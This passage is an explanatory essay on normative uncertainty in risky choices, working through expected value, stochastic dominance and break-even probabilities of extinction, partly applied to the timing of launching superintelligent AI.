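# Normative uncertainty about risky prospects: when is a known distribution of outcomes good enough to accept?

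## What remains uncertain once the probabilities are known

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about how to evaluate something, rather than about the facts. When a decision involves risk, someone may know every possible outcome of an action, and the exact probability of each, and still not know whether to go ahead. Two people may agree on all the outcomes and probabilities and reach opposite conclusions. Moral philosophers and decision theorists study the subject, but engineers, doctors and governments also face it whenever they have to decide how safe something must be.

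Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) describes a gas leak that needs urgent repair in the machine room of a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman at hand, who will fix the leak but then has a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion. Or the manager can release the gas into the open air, which spares the repairman but exposes each of 10,000 people near the plant to a 0.001 probability of dying from the fumes. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 10 for releasing the gas. If the neighbours' fates are independent, the chance that all of them survive the release is about 1 in 22,000, so sending the repairman almost certainly saves lives overall. Hansson nevertheless holds that a rational person may decline to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and would infringe his rights.

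Readers may well disagree with Hansson about this, since ten deaths are a lot to accept for the sake of fairness to one man. But no toxicologist or explosives expert could settle the disagreement, because it is not about anything they study.

### Prospects, baselines and expected value

A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. The baseline is what would happen if one refused the risky option, including any risks that would remain. In the factory, refusing to send the repairman means releasing the gas, so the baseline is also dangerous. A prospect is favourable if it is better than the baseline, or if choosing it is easier to justify. Factual uncertainty is not knowing which outcome will occur or how probable each outcome is. Normative uncertainty here means not knowing how to evaluate outcomes, chances or the imposing of risk, even when the facts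 are known. A prospect is normatively ambivalent if it is favourable on some defensible evaluations and unfavourable on others, as sending in the repairman is.

Known probabilities are an idealization. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that the only clear-cut cases of decisions under risk seem to be textbook ones with fair dice and coins. With a new technology, people usually face factual and normative uncertainty together. Stipulating the probabilities sets aside the factual uncertainty so that we can examine the normative uncertainty separately.

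The standard way to turn a prospect into a single number is to take its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Frank Jackson's example of a physician called Jill, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through, shows the method's appeal. Jill's patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Put the value of a cure at 100, of relief at 90 and of death at −100. Then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, although she knows it is not the best drug. This seems clearly right, yet a rule such as "do whatever is most likely to be best" would select B or C.

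The answer in this example also depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. Suppose the only safe drug made the rash slightly worse, an outcome valued at −10. With the other figures unchanged, Jill ought to toss a coin between B and C, risking a man's life to treat a rash. Hardly anyone would accept that. Most people would conclude that −100 was far too mild a figure for death, and they would revise it without changing any of the probabilities.

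In professional risk analysis, "risk" commonly means probability multiplied by severity, a usage that the encyclopedia's entry on risk traces to an American reactor safety study of 1975. Under this definition, two prospects with the same expected number of deaths carry the same risk. The convention is convenient for engineers, but anyone who adopts it has already answered part of the normative question, perhaps without noticing.

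### Four kinds of normative uncertainty

Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch (2020), in *Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties*, define normative uncertainty more broadly, as a situation in which several incompatible courses of action are each partly defensible morally, or in which no course of action is fully defensible. They distinguish four categories and illustrate them with policies for adapting to climate change.

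Evolutionary normative uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral norm will apply in the future, since technology and moral opinion change. After a flood in 1916, the Dutch dammed off the Zuiderzee, a large estuary, and turned it into a freshwater lake. The dam provided safety at a tolerable price, but it destroyed a rich ecosystem and cut off the fishing villages on the shore from the sea. After the flood of 1953, the Dutch set out to close the Eastern Scheldt in the same way, but by then affordable safety, the norm that had justified the first dam, was no longer enough, because many people found the ecological loss unacceptable. They eventually built a movable barrier, which cost much more but stays open except in danger.

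Theoretical normative uncertainty arises when ethical theories give different answers. In the Mekong Delta in Vietnam, rice farmers behind high dikes can grow three crops a year. Farmers behind the lower "August dikes", which let in the late-summer flood, are poorer and can normally grow only two. As climate change and upstream dams alter the river, the government has to decide whom to help, and the same forecast of the river can lead to two different policies. If the government aims to maximise total production, it will encourage triple cropping, machinery and more valuable crops, and the richer farmers will gain most. If it follows John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off, it will look for ways to supplement the income of the two-crop farmers while their fields are flooded.

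In the conceptual category, people share the relevant values but rank or interpret them differently. Dutch civil engineers and ecologists agree that cost, safety and the environment all matter. Advocates of embankments cite cost-benefit studies in which embankments are much cheaper than nature-based defences. Their opponents reply that such studies leave out the cost of committing the country to embankments permanently and most of the ecological value.

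Epistemic normative uncertainty, the remaining category, covers incomplete knowledge of fundamental phenomena and cases where the same knowledge can be interpreted in several ways. An example is the discount rate, the annual rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits. William Nordhaus used 5.5% and favoured adapting to climate change later, while Nicholas Stern used 1.4% and favoured large efforts to prevent it now. A loss of $1 million a hundred years from now counts as about $4,700 today at Nordhaus's rate and about $250,000 at Stern's.

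This last example may be misplaced. Two economists could agree on every result of climate science and still choose different discount rates because they disagree about what we owe to later generations, which looks more like a theoretical or conceptual dispute. Taebi and colleagues admit that their categories overlap and call them a pragmatic heuristic. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty and Policy*, draws a clearer distinction for the present purpose, between scientific and moral uncertainty, and finds four parallel grounds for each: gaps in what we know, shortcomings of theory, disagreement among competent people, and variability over time. In this scheme, some moral uncertainty rests on an open question of fact. For example, people may doubt whether governments should pay for carbon capture because they suspect that the money would otherwise go to green energy, and evidence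 could bear on that suspicion. Hopster's examples of moral disagreement are of a different kind, such as whether to maximize expected utility or take precautions, or whether only the interests of existing people count.

Stipulating the probabilities removes the kind of doubt in the carbon-capture case but not the other kind. Taebi and colleagues suggest that more knowledge is unlikely to reduce even the epistemic kind of normative uncertainty, and that research can make a controversy worse. This seems about right for discount rates but too strong as a general claim, given cases like carbon capture.

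### Where the disagreement enters

People who agree on a prospect's probabilities can still disagree about three things: how valuable its outcomes are, how to weigh their chances, and whether imposing the risk is permissible.

The most familiar uncertainty is about the value of the outcomes. Jill's figure for death was a small-scale example. On the largest scale, people disagree about why human extinction would be bad. According to a person-affecting view, as the term is used here, only what happens to people who exist now matters to the choice, so extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. According to the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it and whenever they live, so extinction would also be bad because it would prevent all the good lives that future people would have led.

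People who agree on the value of every outcome may still weigh the chances differently. Compare a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who counts deaths equally and maximizes expected value has to choose the small chance of fifty deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk lists this as a criticism of the method, because it rules out taking special care to avoid large disasters, which is a common form of caution. One way to allow such caution is risk aversion, which here means giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability and value alone would give them. Risk aversion is logically consistent even for someone who ranks outcomes purely by total welfare, since, as the encyclopedia's entry on moral decision-making notes,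 such a person need not treat twice the welfare as worth twice as much in a gamble.

The boundary between valuing outcomes and weighing chances is not perfectly sharp. A cautious person could count fifty deaths in one disaster as more than fifty times as bad as one death, and then maximize expected value. They would make the same choices as if they had given extra weight to the chance of disaster, but the justification would differ, and the difference matters when working out what they should think about a new case.

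Knowing the probabilities also leaves open whether anyone may impose the risk at all. Throwing a brick from a tall building at a person below is morally different from throwing one down without checking whether anybody is there, but the difference does not obviously show up in a calculation of probabilities. Hansson points out that people take, run or impose risks, and that it matters whether I stake my own life or yours to make my fortune. Agency, intention and consent therefore count alongside probabilities and values. The encyclopedia's entry on risk has a case that supports Hansson better than his own gas leak does. One option exposes one person to a 0.9 probability of being killed, and the other exposes each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01, so the expected deaths are 0.9 and 1. Unfairly singling out one victim prevents only a tenth of an expected death here, compared with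 about nine in the gas leak.

We can partly avoid this further question by describing the outcomes more fully, so that a violation of somebody's rights counts as one of the bad things in them. But suppose one person recklessly endangers another and, by luck, nobody is harmed. Many people think the reckless person has still done something wrong. The wrong seems to depend on what might have happened, so a description of what did happen will omit it unless the description includes the chances.

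### Why ethics came late to risk

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that asks when people may take risks and when they may expose others to them. It developed because moral philosophy had neglected these questions. Hansson argues that moral philosophers have mostly written about a deterministic world, in which the morally relevant features of an action are fixed and knowable. Standard examples support his claim, such as the trolley problem, in which one person will certainly die if the bystander diverts the runaway trolley and five will certainly die otherwise.

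Philosophers could defend this by a division of labour. Ethicists would assign values to outcomes that are certain, and decision theorists would use those values to work out the value of any mixture, such as a 50% chance of one outcome and a 50% chance of another. Hansson calls the assumption behind this arrangement grossly misleading, because the same judgements about outcomes that are certain are compatible with several sets of judgements about risky ones, and these sets may contradict each other. So somebody has to make a further moral judgement, and neither ethicists nor decision theorists had taken responsibility for it.

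The difficulty becomes clear as soon as one tries to extend a familiar theory. Take the rule that one must not kill an innocent person. If it forbids every action with some chance of killing one, nobody may drive a car through a town. If it forbids only actions above a certain chance, someone has to say where the limit lies, and the rule itself offers no help. A utilitarian might propose to judge an action by what actually comes of it. But then an engineer who sends a heavy load across an unreinforced bridge, with a 50% chance of collapse, will have acted rightly if the bridge happens to hold, and in any case the verdict arrives too late to guide her. The usual utilitarian alternative is to maximize expected utility, which brings back the objections about large disasters and single victims. (Hansson's own proposal makes the acceptability of a risk depend on whether it forms part of a fair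 social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.)

### A numerical case

The following example involves all of these considerations. Suppose that an action will kill everyone on Earth at once with probability p. If it does not, people now living can expect 60 more years of life on average, compared with 40 if nobody takes the action.

The figures come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), a working paper on when it would benefit existing people to launch superintelligent AI, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. The 40 years are roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. The 60 years represent a modest medical success in which people still age. Bostrom's main figure for success is 1,400 years, which serves here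 as a variant. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a roughly 0.07% chance of dying within the year. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate permanently, life expectancy would be about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. Bostrom compares the choice to one faced by a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a dangerous operation. The patient would still be in danger after refusing, just as everyone now alive would still die under the 40-year baseline.

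Measure value in life-years per living person. Let G be the value of success, B the value of the baseline and E the value of extinction, which is 0 because nobody has any years left. The expected value of acting is

(1 − p)G + pE,

which is the same as G − p(G − E). The expected value of refusing is B. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability, the chance of extinction at which accepting and refusing are equally good:

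p* = (G − B) / (G − E).

The break-even probability is the life expectancy gained over the baseline if the action succeeds, divided by the difference in life expectancy between success and extinction. If success means a life expectancy of 60 years, it is 20/60, or about 33%. If success means 1,400 years, it is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. The action raises life expectancy only if the risk of extinction is below the break-even probability. The table below gives the expected years of life per person at several levels of risk.

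| Chance of extinction | Act, success = 60 years | Act, success = 1,400 years | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.4 | 1,386 | 40 |
| 10% | 54 | 1,260 | 40 |
| 33.3% | 40 | 933 | 40 |
| 50% | 30 | 700 | 40 |
| 97.1% | 1.7 | 40 | 40 |

In the bottom row, the risk is 97.1%, so everyone will very probably die today. The average stays at 40 years only because the small remaining chance is a chance of 1,400 years of life. This is correct as a statement about life expectancy, but whether anybody should accept such a prospect is a separate question, and answering yes depends on several assumptions built into the formula without argument.

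One of them is that extinction has a value of exactly 0, meaning that the only loss is living people's remaining years. Anyone who thinks extinction would also be bad for other reasons, such as the loss of all later generations, will put E below zero. At E = −60, for instance, the break-even probability in the 60-year case falls from 33% to 20/120, or about 17%.

Another assumption is that every year of life counts the same, however far off it is, and that chances count in proportion to their probability. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Yet with G = 80 and B = 40 the break-even probability is 50%, so under the formula, accepting that coin flip is exactly as good as refusing it. People who refuse may value later years less or be averse to risk as such, and their refusal alone does not show which.

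Averages also do not show who gains and who loses. If success adds 20 years to every life, a person with 5 years left breaks even at a risk of 20/25, or 80%, while a child with 75 years left breaks even at 20/95, or about 21%. At a risk of 50%, the action is therefore a good bet for the first person but a bad one for the child. The average also does not distinguish a 10% chance that everybody dies from the certain death of a tenth of humanity, chosen by lot. Both come to 54 years per person, but many people would not regard them as equivalent. The calculation also leaves out consent, since the break-even probability is the same whether the whole world has voted for the action or one company takes it without asking.

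The formula also requires a known p, a choice between acting now and never acting, and a fixed baseline. For example, if refusing carried a 10% chance of early extinction from some other cause, B would drop to 36 years. The break-even probability in the 60-year case would then rise to 24/60, or 40%, provided that success removed the other danger.

The formula also works with only one evaluation at a time. Someone who is unsure whether the person-affecting view or the total view is correct has more than one candidate value for each of E, G and B. They therefore have at least two break-even probabilities, possibly very far apart, and need a further principle to get from these to a decision.

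## When every reasonable valuation gives the same verdict

If all of someone's candidate evaluations favour the same option, they need no further principle to choose it. Whether a prospect is normatively ambivalent depends on which evaluations count as defensible, and more prospects become ambivalent as people accept more evaluations.

Some choices are settled even if people agree only on how the outcomes rank from worst to best, and not on how much better one is than another.

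### Better chances at every level

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) compares two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. Heads is the better ticket to hold if the coin lands heads. But both tickets give a 50% chance of winning at least $1, and only Tails gives any chance of winning $2. Tails therefore has first-order stochastic dominance over Heads, which means it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

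Dominance depends only on the order of the outcomes. If one option dominates another, everyone who accepts that order and maximizes expected value will prefer it, however much better they think one outcome is than another. If neither dominates, each has the higher expected value under some valuation that fits the order. The best-known rivals to expected-value maximization, including theories that weight risks differently, also favour the dominant option. Tarsney's informal explanation is that, whatever merit someone cites in the dominated option, the other option is at least as likely to turn out at least that good.

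### Extinction risk on both sides

In the numerical case, refusing carries a chance q of extinction and accepting carries a chance p, which includes every danger that remains after accepting. Everyone agrees that success is better than the baseline and that the baseline is better than extinction. The table shows the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome when q is 10%.

| At least as good as | Refuse, q = 10% | Accept, p = 5% | Accept, p = 20% |
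|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Baseline | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| Success | 0% | 95% | 80% |

Accepting at 5% dominates refusing because two figures in its column are higher and none is lower. Accepting at 20% does not, because it gives an 80% chance of doing at least as well as the baseline, while refusing gives 90%. In general, accepting dominates exactly when p is at most q. Refusing gives no chance of success, so it dominates only if accepting means certain extinction.

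Every p above q and below 100% is therefore ambivalent. To check this, put extinction at 0, success at 1 and the baseline at b, somewhere in between. Accepting is worth 1 − p and refusing is worth (1 − q)b, so accepting is better when

b < (1 − p) / (1 − q).

If p is larger than q, the fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1, so b can fall on either side of it. For p = 20% and q = 10%, the fraction is about 0.89. Counting life-years puts b at 40/60, which favours accepting. Someone who thinks success would be only a slight improvement on the present might put b at 0.95, and should refuse.

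This zone is very wide. If refusing were perfectly safe, it would include both a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction and a 99% chance. Someone would have to set b above 0.999999999 to refuse the one-in-a-billion risk, which many people will doubt is defensible. Narrower limits on b give a narrower zone. For example, if everyone placed b between 0.5 and 0.99, and q were 10%, only risks between about 11% and 55% would be ambivalent. But ranking the outcomes is not enough to establish such limits.

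### Adding risk aversion

First-order dominance allows for any attitude to risk, including a taste for it. We might expect more agreement if everyone were averse to risk, and second-order stochastic dominance captures the preferences that risk-averse people share. A prospect's average shortfall from a given level of value is the average amount by which its outcomes fall below that level, counting outcomes above it as zero. One prospect second-order dominates another if its average shortfall is never larger and is smaller at some level.

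The coin flip from the previous section, between doubling a remaining 40 years and dying immediately, is an example.

| Life-years | Chance of this or less: refuse | Chance of this or less: coin flip | Average shortfall: refuse | Average shortfall: coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 60 | 100% | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 40 | 40 |

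The shortfalls are running totals of the cumulative probabilities. Between 0 and 20 years, for instance, the coin flip's cumulative probability is 50%, which adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 years to its shortfall. Refusing never has the larger shortfall, so anyone who is at all averse to risk in years of life will refuse, although neither option first-order dominates the other.

In the extinction case, this does not shrink the ambivalent zone if people agree only on the order of the outcomes. Measuring shortfalls requires a scale, and b can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For every p above q, accepting has the higher expected value on some scale, and a prospect with the higher expected value cannot be second-order dominated.

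If people also agree to measure outcomes in life-years, assuming risk aversion settles some cases when the risk is high. With q = 0 and success worth 60 years, refusing second-order dominates accepting whenever p is at least 33.3%, the break-even probability for expected life-years. Below that, a risk-neutral person accepts and a sufficiently cautious one refuses, even at 0.001%. With success worth 1,400 years, they all refuse only when p is at least about 97%. The assumption of risk aversion never raises the highest risk that everyone accepts, which remains q.

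### What the comparison leaves out

Suppose a natural pandemic has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a laboratory can prevent it with a procedure that itself has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Going ahead dominates doing nothing, but someone who thinks causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them may object.

Like the break-even probability, dominance doesn't account for consent or for who bears the risk. For instance, if the pandemic is thirty years away, people who will die before then face the danger of the procedure but have no years of life to gain from it.

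The delay also complicates the ranking, because extinction in thirty years is presumably better than extinction today, since people get to live for those thirty years. If we treat the two as different outcomes, the procedure has a 5% chance of the worst outcome, extinction today, and refusing it has none. Going ahead then no longer dominates unless its risk is zero. The result that accepting dominates whenever p is at most q therefore depends on counting the two extinctions as equally bad.

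People may also dispute the ranking, for instance by denying that a society of very long-lived people would be an improvement, or by ranking extinction above survival. Some moral views are hard to state as a ranking of outcomes. One is the idea, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we have a duty not to create bad lives but no duty to create good ones.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

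Tarsney argues that dominance settles many more choices than it seems to, at least for people who care about the total amount of value in the world. These people do not know how much value the world contains apart from the effects of their choice. This unknown amount is part of every outcome, and including it can make one option dominate another when it otherwise would not.

Suppose an action has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. The total value, measured in lives, is the background value plus the action's effect. For any total x, success raises the total to at least x if the background was below x by no more than two lives, and failure drops it below x if the background was at x or above it by less than one life. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the action raises the chance of reaching x as long as backgrounds just below x are not much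 less likely than those just above. If this holds for every x, the action dominates doing nothing.

The condition holds if the uncertainty is spread widely enough and its tails do not thin out too fast. In one illustration, the agent is 95% confident that the background lies within 500 lives of zero. An action has a 50% chance of costing one life and a probability r of saving two. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if r is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if r is above about 0.25226. If the possible gain is 2,000 lives instead, these thresholds become 0.00025 and about 0.003, so dominance requires a probability more than ten times as high. Dominance therefore gives nearly the same verdicts as expected value for ordinary gambles, but it leaves the agent more freedom over tiny chances of enormous gains.

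We can do the same calculation for extinction. Let refusing be safe, let success be worth 60 years, and let everyone care about total life-years. With the shape of background uncertainty that Tarsney uses in this illustration (a double-exponential distribution with scale s, measured in life-years per living person), accepting dominates when

p / (1 − p) < (1 − e^(−20/s)) / (e^(40/s) − 1),

and refusing dominates when

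p / (1 − p) > (e^(20/s) − 1) / (1 − e^(−40/s)).

| 95% range of the background, in life-years per living person | Accepting dominates below | Refusing dominates above |
|---|---|---|
| ±30 | 2% | 87% |
| ±300 | 27% | 40% |
| ±3,000 | 32.7% | 34.0% |

In the bottom row, the most cautious person has to accept a 30% risk of extinction and the boldest has to refuse a 35% risk, so almost no disagreement about risk remains. People can still disagree about value, because the calculation assumes that everyone assigns 0, 40 and 60 to the three outcomes, and somebody who also counts future generations would assign different values.

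The size of the background uncertainty also matters. Tarsney's conservative lower bound for its spread is about a billion lives, only an eighth of the number of people at stake here. A spread that small would leave the zone almost as wide as before. The argument depends on his further claim that the spread is much larger, because we know so little about how big the universe is or how many beings live in it.

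Tarsney admits it is counterintuitive that distant beings whom we can never affect should determine whether we gamble with the lives of everyone on Earth. He defends the idea with the story of Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, who must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose that, whichever he chooses, a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, often in the thousands. For any number of years, the gamble now gives him a better chance of ending up with at least that many, so he ought to take it.

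This is convincing for Methuselah, because all the years are his. It is less convincing for humanity, unless one already believes that our welfare should be added to that of distant strangers. Someone who asks only what a choice does to those it affects can reasonably leave the strangers out. If the universe is infinite, it is also unclear how the sum should work, though Tarsney points out that expected value faces at least as much trouble there.

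Tarsney goes further and suggests that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates, and proposes dominance as a backup when expected values fail. The extinction case gives this objection some support because, without much background uncertainty, Tarsney's rule would permit someone either to accept a 99% risk of extinction or to refuse a risk of one in a billion.

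### Outcomes that cannot be fully ranked

So far, everyone has been able to rank the outcomes. But someone might have no preference between a very long life in a transformed society and an ordinary life in a familiar one, without thinking them equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to either would make it better than the other. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes preferences that are insensitive to such "mild sweetening", so the person still has no preference after one option is slightly improved.

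In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody presents Hare's puzzle with two closed boxes. A fair coin has determined which box contains a skiing holiday and which a beach holiday. You have no preference between the holidays, and adding $20 to either would not give you one. Someone now adds $20 to the larger box. The puzzle is whether you must take the larger box.

One answer is yes, because only the outcomes and their probabilities matter. Each box offers an even chance of either holiday, and the larger box also offers $20. The rival answer is that you may take either box, because however the coin landed, you would not prefer the contents of the larger box to those of the other. Doody shows that the ideas behind these answers conflict, given two modest assumptions. If only outcomes and probabilities matter, you were indifferent between the boxes before the $20 was added. The $20 certainly improves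 the larger box. If you prefer an improved option to anything you rated equal to the original, you must now prefer the larger box, but under the rival answer you may take either.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that one is required to take the sweetened gamble. In their version, the prizes are a career as a lawyer, which pays better, and a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. Both gambles give an even chance of each career, so they are equally good in terms of fulfilment, and the one with an extra dollar of salary is better in terms of money.

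Defenders of the permissive answer can say that you may adopt the attitude you would have if you knew how the coin had landed. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this does not always work. If one ticket pays a better prize on heads and another pays it on tails, you know that you would prefer one of them if you knew the result, but for now you should be indifferent.

They also have a more direct argument. You should not care which side of a fair coin brings you an apple and which brings poison, and the same goes for an orange and poison. From this they derive that you should not care which side brings the apple and which the orange, even if you cannot rank the fruit. The derivation assumes that preferences are transitive and that, when comparing two gambles, you can ignore circumstances in which they have the same result. Some theories of risk aversion reject the second assumption, but their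 supporters can still accept dominance for other reasons. The case for taking the $20 seems stronger, since the permissive answer lets you turn down a benefit that nothing in the other box offsets.

Suppose refusing and accepting carry the same risk of extinction, from the same cause. If humanity survives, one choice leads to the familiar future and the other to the transformed one, and an unknown fact determines which leads to which, with even odds. Accepting also cures a minor disease. Anyone who looks only at outcomes and probabilities has to accept, whereas the permissive answer allows refusal.

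In a simpler case, accepting leads to the transformed future and refusing leads to the familiar one, unless extinction comes first. If we cannot rank the two futures, accepting does not dominate refusing even when accepting is safer, because it gives no chance of an outcome at least as good as the familiar future. This holds even if accepting carries a 1% risk of extinction and refusing carries a 99% risk. Hardly anyone would think it reasonable to refuse in that case, so even people who cannot rank the two futures need some idea of how much better each is than extinction.

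## How the value placed on survival and extinction changes the verdict

In the numerical case, success is worth 20 more years of life than the baseline and 60 more than extinction. People who agree about the first figure can still disagree greatly about the second, and some think extinction would be better than survival.

People disagree about whether human extinction would be bad if nobody died early. Suppose everyone on Earth freely decides to have no children, and the last person dies contentedly 120 years from now. Some people see nothing bad in this, because they think extinction is bad only for the suffering and early deaths it involves, and here it involves none. Others think it would be a catastrophe, because of everything later generations would have been and done. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought a universal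 refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable. Still others think the world would be better without us.

If a superintelligent AI killed everyone, people from all three camps could call it terrible. Almost all of those who would welcome an end to humanity still condemn killing. The philosopher David Benatar, probably the best known of them, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. But how much risk of such a killing to accept depends heavily on the reasons behind each position.

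### Counting only the people alive now

On a person-affecting view, extinction is only as bad as the harm it does to living people. If it costs them only their remaining years, the break-even probability is 33%, as before. If extinction also took a week, and people would give up five years of life to avoid the terror of it, then E is −5 and the break-even probability falls to 20/65, or about 31%.

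The quality of life after success matters more. Bostrom allows for this by multiplying years of life by a quality weight. If life after success were twice as good as life now, the 60 years would count as 120, and the break-even probability would rise to 80/120, or 67%.

Many people will object that this view leaves out most of what is at stake, since it treats the absence of all later generations as no loss. Its defenders reply that someone who never exists is not deprived of anything. They can add that living people care about what happens after they die. Parents want their children to have families, and scientists want others to continue their work. If people would give up ten years of life so that the world could go on after them, the break-even probability falls to 20/70, or 29%. This is a small change, and it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that future people matter for their own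 sake. Bostrom set the impersonal perspective aside for reasons of length and doesn't claim that the person-affecting one is complete. He warns that a judgement about the best timeline would have to include other important factors.

### Counting everyone who could live

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

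We can apply Parfit's comparison to the numerical case. Suppose that, if humanity survives, later generations will have a total of 960 life-years for each person now alive. This figure is modest, since a population of today's size would live that much in 960 years. Together with the average of 40 years that living people have left, this makes peace worth 1,000 life-years per living person. A war that kills 99% of people removes 39.6 of these, provided that the survivors rebuild and later generations are as large as they would have been. Killing the last 1% removes the other 960.4. If only living people count, the two losses are 39.6 and 0.4.

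Adding 960 to both survival outcomes makes success worth 1,020 and the baseline 1,000. Success is still only 20 better than the baseline, but extinction is now 1,020 worse than success, so the break-even probability of extinction falls from 33% to 20/1,020, or about 2%.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) considers a much larger future. If a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, there could be at least 10^16 more human lives of normal length. The total would be higher if humanity settles space or if future minds run on computers. To count the absence of these lives as a loss, Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. If each life lasts about a century, 10^16 lives come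 to 125 million life-years for each person now alive, which makes the break-even probability about 1 in 6 million.

The calculations so far assume that refusing is safe. Suppose instead that refusing carries a 10% chance of early extinction from some other cause, and that success would remove this danger. With 960 life-years for later generations, the baseline is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, and the break-even probability rises to 120/1,020, or about 12%. The table gives the results for both versions of success.

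| Life-years of later generations, per living person | Success = 60, refusing safe | Success = 60, refusing has 10% risk | Success = 1,400, refusing safe | Success = 1,400, refusing has 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 40% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| 960 | 2% | 12% | 58% | 62% |
| 125 million | 0.000016% | 10% | 0.001% | 10% |

Refusing is therefore not always the right choice on the total view. As the future gets larger, the benefits to living people matter less, and the break-even probability approaches the risk of refusing. In the bottom row, the right choice is almost always whichever option is less likely to end in extinction. This is close to Bostrom's maxipok rule of thumb, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. (An existential catastrophe is the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its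 potential.) The result depends on success removing the other danger. If the 10% risk remained after success, the break-even probability in the 960 case would go back to 2%.

One can also accept the total view but doubt that the future is so large. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century and never managed to reduce it, it would last only about five more centuries on average. At today's population, that is about 500 life-years per living person, including the years of people now alive. The break-even probability would then be about 4% if refusing were safe. So someone who believes the risk is high and will stay high has less reason to think that extinction now would mean the loss of an astronomical number of lives.

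The verdict also depends on what would exist after us. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, because he holds that belonging to our biological species is not what we have reason to value. If an AI killed everyone and then built a civilization of beings whose lives were as valuable as ours, the total view would count their lives. In the 960 case, if their civilization were worth half as much as the human future it replaced, E would be 480 and the break-even probability would be 20/540, or about 4%. If it were worth as much, the figure would return to 33%. Bostrom cautions that a successor species might lack the qualities we value, and intelligence alone does not guarantee them. On a person-affecting view, the successors make no difference to the verdict.

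### Changes to the future that survives

The calculations above assume that later generations fare equally well whether or not we act, which matters a great deal when the future is large. Suppose success would also make later generations' future 5% more valuable. With 125 million life-years at stake and refusal safe, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 6 million to nearly 5%. If success would instead make their future 5% less valuable, then on the total view we should reject the action even with no risk of extinction.

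*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses an example of this kind against maxipok. In the example, advanced bioweapons threaten humanity, and governments can reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0% by forming a strong world government. But that government would make civilization more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently reducing its value by 5%. If the value of an undamaged future is 100, forming the government yields 95 for certain, whereas refusing yields an expected 0.99 × 100 = 99. Under maxipok, governments should form the world government, even though it is the worse option.

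Someone could defend maxipok by claiming that futures fall into two groups, one almost worthless and the other extremely good, with little in between. In that case, hardly anything would matter except which group we end up in. One argument for this claim is that any reasonably good civilization will eventually discover what is best and bring it about. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it in order to keep his present aims.

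Another argument is that value has an upper limit. Suppose the future held a hundred billion happy and free people at any time, with little suffering, a restored natural world, and bargaining instead of war. Many people would find it hard to believe that any other future is so much better that we should give this one up for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value levels off in this way, many different futures could be close to the maximum.

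*Beyond Existential Risk* acknowledges the appeal of this idea but rejects it as a sufficient defence, along with the suggestion that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. It adds that different groups may divide up the resources of the future and use some well and others badly. It also argues that the two-group picture fails once we account for uncertainty about morality and the facts. These objections are persuasive reasons not to treat extinction as the only thing that matters. How much they change the break-even probability depends on whether an action today can alter the quality of civilization for as long as civilization lasts, which is largely a factual question.

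### Animals and lives barely worth living

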